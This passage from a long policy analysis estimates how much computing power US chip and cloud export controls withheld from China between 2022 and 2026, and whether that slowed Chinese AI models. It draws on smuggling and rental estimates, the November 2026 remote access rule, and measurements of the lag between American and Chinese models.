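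An often-quoted forecast by McGuire puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He meant this as a generous upper estimate, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as he thought likely. His central estimate was under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Both estimates fall from 2026 to 2027 because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

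These percentages leave out other companies in both countries. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's own AI computing power, and Google and Amazon add a good deal to the American total. The figures also cover only new production, not the chips each country already has, and China has many Nvidia chips from earlier years. Finally, they measure rated arithmetic speed. Huawei does better on memory speed and links thousands of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each, though its software probably wastes more of their computing power.

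Since both estimates were made, Huawei has also moved up the expected launch of its next AI chip by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times. That chip needs more memory than the current one, so an early launch may not add much to total output while HBM is scarce.

### When China might catch up

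Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It expects CXMT to devote about 20 times as much factory capacity to HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025, which would ease the HBM shortage. Huawei's weaker processors would then limit it more than memory would. In an optimistic case with still more memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028.

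The investment firm Bernstein seems to disagree. It expects Chinese companies to supply 55 per cent of the country's AI chips by 2027 and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028, Forkast reports. But Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, not with American supply. The Chinese share of the market rises whenever imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Both forecasts could be right if Chinese companies plan smaller data centres than American companies do. If they want as much computing power as their American rivals, Bernstein's forecast looks much too high.

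Huawei is more cautious about its chips than some industry observers. Its head of chips, He Tingbo, said in May 2026 that its products would be competitive "in the coming 10 years" (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Industry observers in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) expect much greater breakthroughs within three years, but don't say what they would be. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

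Several of these forecasters have a stake in the answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted permission to sell to China, said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were very close behind. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight because Epoch publishes its model and assumptions, although it has to guess at smuggling and at yields in Chinese factories. Even at the extremes of its estimates for 2026, Huawei produces no more than 6 per cent as much as Nvidia.

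### A data centre beside an enrichment plant

The largest data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, such a site holds around 500,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At roughly $40,000 each, the chips alone cost about $20 billion. The site uses 10,000 to 30,000 times as much power as an enrichment plant that could make enough uranium for one simple bomb a year.

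A Chinese version would need still more power. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's large system uses 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing. They also expect China to have enough spare electricity in 2030 for about 110 gigawatts of data centres at Nvidia's level of efficiency, so China can probably supply the power needed.

Satellite images easily show a site of this size, with its cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are computing. A developer could also divide the chips among several smaller sites, though the computing would be somewhat slower. The comparison applies only to frontier AI, because older models can run on equipment that fits in an ordinary building.

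| | Frontier data centre (about 1 gigawatt) | Enrichment plant (one simple bomb a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One for EUV machines; three for HBM; three for the most advanced chip factories | 6 to 59 for each sensitive item; most industrial states could make basic centrifuges themselves |
| Cost | At least $20 billion for the chips, plus buildings and power supply | Under $10 million for simple centrifuges, in 2012 dollars, plus building and pipework |
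| Power use | About 1,000,000 kilowatts | About 30 to 100 kilowatts |
| Visibility | Easy to see from space, though its use is not | Fits in a small building; the first Soviet plant stayed secret for about 34 years |
| Time to reproduce | One to three years with imported chips; China has worked on its own lithography machines for 20 years and still relies on ASML's | One to three years to develop a centrifuge, then about a year to make 5,000 |

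## What US chip and cloud controls withheld from China, 2022 to 2026

The US controls on China are the only large test so far of whether chips are easier to deny than enrichment plants. The test is imperfect because the United States denied chips to China without slowing its own AI, changed the rules nearly every year, and often made changes that Chinese buyers saw coming. The controls withheld a great deal of computing power. Chinese companies still obtained foreign computing power, probably most of it legally, by buying chips that the rules permitted or renting computing time abroad.

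### How the chip rules changed

The rules of October 2022 required a licence for chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips, and for many of the machines that make them. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but had slower connections. Slower connections hinder the training of large models, but good engineers can work around part of the loss. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips close to the best in the world.

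In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection test with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on TPP per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when Washington required a licence for them too. Those roughly 1.5 million chips had the combined arithmetic speed of only 220,000 H100s. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports.

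None of these rules could recover chips that Nvidia had already delivered. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a press report that High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm behind DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022.

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the same rule brought more foreign-made goods under American law. A January 2025 rule set out how chip factories and packaging companies should check their customers, after Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through another company.

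The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have gone much further by dividing the world into tiers and capping chip imports even for friendly countries such as Switzerland. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier could have imported 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, during which data centres in Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia's best chips without such a cap.

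### Licences for the H200

The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump called the payment a tariff. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the bureau began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

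The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the new policy could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. If Epoch's later, higher estimate of Huawei's output is right, the two amounts would be roughly equal. The policy permitted more computing power than smugglers had probably moved in the previous two years.

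However, permission to sell chips did not guarantee their delivery. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) mentions reports that licences covered no more than 75,000 chips per customer. Chinese companies also needed their own government's consent to buy, as they had with the H20.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

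The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It makes remote access a controlled *use* of the chips. It does not treat remote access as an export, although some accounts describe it that way. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after it has received its chips.

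"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. To find a chip's TPP, the rules multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

The same limit equals about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about a megawatt, a thousandth of what the largest data centres of 2026 draw. It would be far too small to train a frontier model but could train a modest one or serve many users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one.

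Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective mainly because operators need new chips every year or two, and an operator content with the chips it has would lose less.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than other countries to let chips be diverted. American companies can still equip their own data centres there without a licence. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US control system. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways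 to show that an order from a designer in a restricted country is harmless.

Some renting remains legal. The licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It covers data centres overseas, but according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

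Suppliers reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's findings, values the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. These reactions show that companies take the rule seriously, but they do not yet show how much computing power it will deny, because delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence.

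### Model weights and access to models

The November rule also removed a control. The AI Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some advanced AI models on the control list, as entry 4E091, so sending them abroad would have required a licence. The bureau deleted the entry along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced the rule, so no company lost a protection it had been relying on, but no control comparable to those on chips now covers finished models.

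The government has restricted access to particular models instead. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration limited foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest models. Officials had concluded that the models' hacking abilities, together with a reported way to bypass their safeguards, could threaten national security in foreign hands. The measure covered two named models, whereas entry 4E091 would have covered a whole class. It limited foreign access without restraining development at home, and Anthropic went on developing stronger models.

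### How many chips smugglers moved

There are three public estimates of how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch made its own for both years. The table gives central estimates in H100 equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | Epoch AI | Earlier estimate |
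|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS |
| 2025 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), Zakaria |
| Both years | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1,300,000), Zakaria |

Epoch's figures are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers moved newer chips. It assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method for estimating sales inside China.

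Prosecutors and journalists have identified cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, although it alleges that most of the servers went there. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nobody has proved where its missing chips went.

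Epoch estimates total smuggling from the known cases by guessing what share of all cases has been detected. Its central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025 at the upper end of Epoch's estimate of the total, and less than a fifth at the lower end.

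CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That fits its estimate for the year, but sellers may advertise chips they do not have, and CNAS considers the data unreliable.

### The 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis stated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and a Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts. If all the chips were H100s, there would be about 1.1 million of them. If all were Blackwells, they would be equivalent to nearly 2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch's central estimate, but it includes most of 2026, so both could be right.

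Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This mismatch proves little on its own, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

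The price is better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which only AI servers normally cost, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at no less than about $11 billion for 2026. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, that would buy around 620,000 H100 equivalents, about the same as Epoch's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of these servers may have been legal, though, because Washington began licensing H200s in 2026.

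Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a smaller discrepancy that is harder to explain away. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap covers only one route over two years, so it supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents but cannot establish whether that total was 500,000 or 1.5 million.

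### Rented computing power

Rented chips are even harder to count, because no border authority records them and cloud companies do not publish the figures. King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that American chip companies had sold since 2022, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing power set aside for American AI labs. That left an estimated 9 million or so available to rent, which King used as the upper limit on Chinese rentals. For a lower limit, King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, about 670,000. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower limit, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million.

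The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that the Chinese technology company Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 50 times the limit in the November rule. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers had reserved computing power for five to seven years. Carnegie says all this was legal at the time. Morrison Foerster notes that other lawyers could contest the November rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

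On the central estimates, Chinese companies gained at least as much computing power by renting chips as by smuggling them. But because a cloud company can cut off a customer, much of this computing power was available only as long as the United States allowed it. If the February deadline holds, it will be the first large test of whether a state can take back computing power that a rival already uses.

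### Who checks

The bureau has few people to enforce these rules. As late as 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which much of the suspicious trade passed. *Beyond Chips* says AI chips keep reaching banned countries mainly because there is no effective way to track them at scale. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would require better tracking. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clearer authority over cloud services.

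The Megaspeed case shows that enforcement is weak, but also that a single dominant supplier can help with it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. By Epoch's account, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch says it is possible that none did. Nuclear suppliers could rarely attempt such a count because there were so many of them.

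But a government that relies on the supplier's count depends on a company that profits from the sales. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and was then reinstated. At a Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, senators questioned him about smuggling. According to ABC News, lawmakers also said that testimony from Nvidia's general counsel differed from Huang's.

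The White House seems to have lost some confidence in its own regulator as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The bureau must still enforce it, which will require knowing more than how many chips pass through a port. Officials have to find out who rents a data centre's chips, who owns the tenant, and whether several sites are working as one.

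### How much computing power the controls denied

Estimating how much computing power the controls withheld requires a guess at what China would have bought without them. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue had come from selling chips that now needed licences to China and a few other restricted countries. Epoch's figures imply that the world had AI computing power equal to about 22 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If China had held the same 20 to 25 per cent share of that total, it would have had the equivalent of 4.4 to 5.5 million.

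Legal imports and domestic chips gave China about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, on Epoch's figures. Smuggling added about 0.66 million and rented chips between 0.67 and 1 million, for a total of 2.5 to 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports almost the same range, 2.5 to 2.8 million, from separate estimates of what China had acquired and what its AI industry appeared to be using.

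On these assumptions, the controls denied China 1.5 to 3 million H100 equivalents, or a third to a half of what it would otherwise have had. Without smuggling and renting, the shortfall would have been 3.2 to 4.3 million, so smuggling and renting offset roughly a third to a half of the controls' effect.

The shortfall estimate has a wide margin of error. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch's range, the shortfall could be as small as 0.6 million. Nvidia's Chinese sales in 2023 may also have been unusually high because customers were stocking up before the next rule. And without controls, China would have had less reason to pay for Huawei's chips, so some of its domestic supply would not have existed.

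The number of chips denied to China probably grew in 2026, because the industry's output grew. Nvidia's output for the year is equal to about 23 million H100s, more than the world's total stock twelve months earlier. A share of 20 to 25 per cent would have given China 4.6 to 5.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch estimates that China's own factories will make about 1.1 million, and the $11 billion of suspicious trade would add about 0.6 million, for a total of 1.7 million. If Nvidia also delivered every H200 that the January rule could permit, the total would rise to 2.7 million. China would still be short by roughly 2 to 4 million for the year, before counting any growth in rented chips.

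## Whether less computing power has slowed Chinese AI

By the end of 2025, chip controls had probably left China with a third to a half less computing power than it would otherwise have had. For a state that wants to slow its own AI, this matters only if China's models have improved more slowly as a result. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the American frontier on one broad index, and the lag was four to eight months by other measurements from 2026. One might have expected a much longer lag given the difference in computing power.

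### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models, which stay on their developers' computers. This comparison roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest proprietary ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first scored as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed without a stronger open-weight model appearing.

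Epoch AI counts back the same way on its own index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so Moonshot was nearly seven months behind. Chinese models have also lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. American models would have taken about five and a half months to gain 8 points at their 2024 and 2025 pace, so the same difference in score means fewer months when the leaders are improving faster.

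Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months. For proprietary models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

*2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74*

Mozilla promotes open software, but its result is close to Epoch's.

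The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumed that success depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI estimated these numbers from the test results and scaled ability so that every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

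The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model matched American models only two months old. CAISI also used tests that developers could not see in advance. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers sometimes end up in its training data, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap.

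The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed Kimi K3, which came out in July, well below the newest American models in hacking. All these figures cover only public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

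Gaps given as percentages look smaller but are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. A few points can hide a large difference near the top of a test, where a model that scores 90 per cent makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that scores 96 per cent.

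### Signs of a shortage

Chinese AI executives say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted US chips to China "huge, really huge".

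These statements deserve some weight because executives rarely admit weaknesses publicly. But executives who want subsidies or permission to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress the shortage. Anthropic chose which remarks to quote, and it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls.

The shortage has also limited service to customers. When demand for DeepSeek's R1 model surged in February 2025, the company stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it did not have enough servers. Serving fewer users could eventually affect the models too, because the company collects less feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that proprietary developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users.

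Chinese training runs were small until at least late 2025. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) judged the most capable Chinese model at its release, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. That is a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the US company xAI. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative.

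The Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast, and it comes from anonymous sources.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute

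Epoch's figures also contain the best evidence against a large effect. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only 2.4 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Grok 4 came out four months earlier, however, so Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could use newer methods. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, expected the difference in compute to show by now. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* reports that he finds it "surprising" that the best closed models did not extend their lead. He adds that these closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

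Part of the explanation is that ability grows much more slowly than compute. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with an example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. A developer with a tenth of the money therefore scores 20 percentage points lower. In the same way, a large shortage of chips can leave a fairly small gap in test scores.

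A country with too few chips overall can still have enough for one large training run. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, about 4,000 H100s could train Kimi K2 Thinking in a month. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 120,000 for four months. China had access to the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips, so even the larger run would have used about 5 per cent of them. But many of those chips were slower models, and they belonged to many companies that also needed them for customers and experiments. The shortage probably affects how many ideas a company can test more than whether it can train one good model.

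### The dispute over DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek had also reported spending $6 million to train V3, the model on which R1 was built. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

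Amodei disagreed. The $6 million covered one training run and left out research, staff and buying chips. Anthropic had trained a comparable model 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so V3's low cost was roughly what that trend predicted. Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion and perhaps a third to a half as many as a large American developer had. Some had been legal when DeepSeek bought them, and others were probably smuggled.

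Nvidia, which profits from sales to China, described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the controls. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but if his estimate of DeepSeek's chips was right, DeepSeek was not yet very short of them. R1 would then be weak evidence about the effect of scarcity.

Later releases support each side in part. DeepSeek fell further behind. Its V3.2, from December 2025, scored slightly below a level that OpenAI had reached seven and a half months earlier, and CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind. But other Chinese companies narrowed the gap. On the index that Raschka uses, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. As of December 2026, that index did not show the controls widening the gap.

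### Chips from before the ban and from abroad

Stockpiles help explain DeepSeek's early success. They explain less about 2026, because frontier training runs have grown and the stockpiled chips have aged.

Smuggled and rented chips, which offset much of the controls' effect, went partly to the strongest developers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 therefore partly reflect leaks in the controls and do not show what China could do without foreign chips.

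The controls may also need more time to work, because data centres use chips for several years and Chinese companies could legally buy good ones until late 2023. American developers began training on large numbers of Nvidia's newer chips only after that. If delay is the main explanation, the gap should have begun to widen in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average lag of open-weight models grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In Raschka's later figures, the gap narrowed. Both changes are too small to show whether delay is the main explanation.

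### Better algorithms

Better methods let Kimi K2 Thinking score 19 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index with a fifth of the training compute. That 19-point gain is almost as large as the one American models made between June 2024 and August 2025.

American companies use better methods too, so this explains why Chinese models improve but not why they keep up. To keep up, Chinese engineers would have to be more efficient than American ones or adopt American ideas quickly. Some evidence suggests that they are at least as efficient. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Alibaba each released an open model trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and Alibaba's scored 145 to OpenAI's 140. But the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had designed its model to be cheap to run.

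Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. If so, the American advantage should compound, especially as AI does more of the research. The argument is plausible, but the measured gap does not yet show this.

### Distillation

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) lets a developer benefit from computing power that someone else paid for. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry.

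Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic sides with Washington, and warned in July that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Two months earlier it had called the chip controls "incredibly successful". Both claims can be true, but Anthropic used both to ask for tighter controls.

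A partial test began in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to these safeguards. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A few companies can therefore achieve little by refusing access if their competitors still allow it.

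Distillation may also make the lag measured during a race overstate how long the United States would stay ahead after slowing down. It helps Chinese developers follow American models as they improve. If the United States stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have no new abilities to copy, but they could still use the existing models to close the remaining gap.

### What would have happened without the controls

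China's stable lag behind the United States doesn't show whether chip controls have slowed its AI. If China had been able to buy Nvidia's best chips freely since 2022, it might have overtaken the United States, or it might be as far behind as it is now. Epoch's figures for the gap begin in 2023, after the first controls, so they can't be used to compare the gap before and after.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent, which it calls a record low. State media have an obvious interest in making the controls look futile. But even an accurate figure could not show that they are, because it does not measure how large the gap would have been without them.

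Chinese companies can also be compared with developers that can buy chips freely. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 4 points below one Alibaba had released a week earlier. So a developer can fall behind even when export controls don't restrict it. But Amazon and Mistral differ from Chinese companies in money, staff and aims, so neither comparison shows how Moonshot would have done with more chips.

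The remote access rule allows a better comparison, between companies that relied heavily on chips rented abroad and those that relied on chips in China, before and after the rule's February 2027 deadline. If the first group slows down more, the loss of computing power is a likely cause. Companies that rented heavily may also have relied more on distillation, so the comparison would work best if licensing cut off some companies but spared similar ones. It would measure the effect of losing rented chips, not of all the controls since 2022. One early sign will be the release date of Moonshot's Kimi K4. At the company's usual pace, it would be due around January 2027, but if the company's forecast is right, it won't arrive until the middle of the year.

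## Retaliation, and whether supplier countries hold together

Data centres have until February 2027 to get licences for their large Chinese customers, but the United States may not keep that rule in force. In November 2025 it suspended another export control six weeks after introducing it, as part of a deal with China over rare earths. US allies are also resisting pressure to sell China fewer chipmaking machines, and US chip policy has changed direction four times since April 2025.

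### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are 17 metals that many countries have in the ground but few can separate from one another. Small amounts go into the strongest permanent magnets, which electric cars, missiles, hard disks and lithography machines need. China refines about nine-tenths of the rare earths used in magnets and makes a similar share of the magnets.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories ran out of magnets within weeks. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over magnets.

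At the end of September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then the Entity List had restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary. The new rule also restricted any company at least half owned by listed ones.

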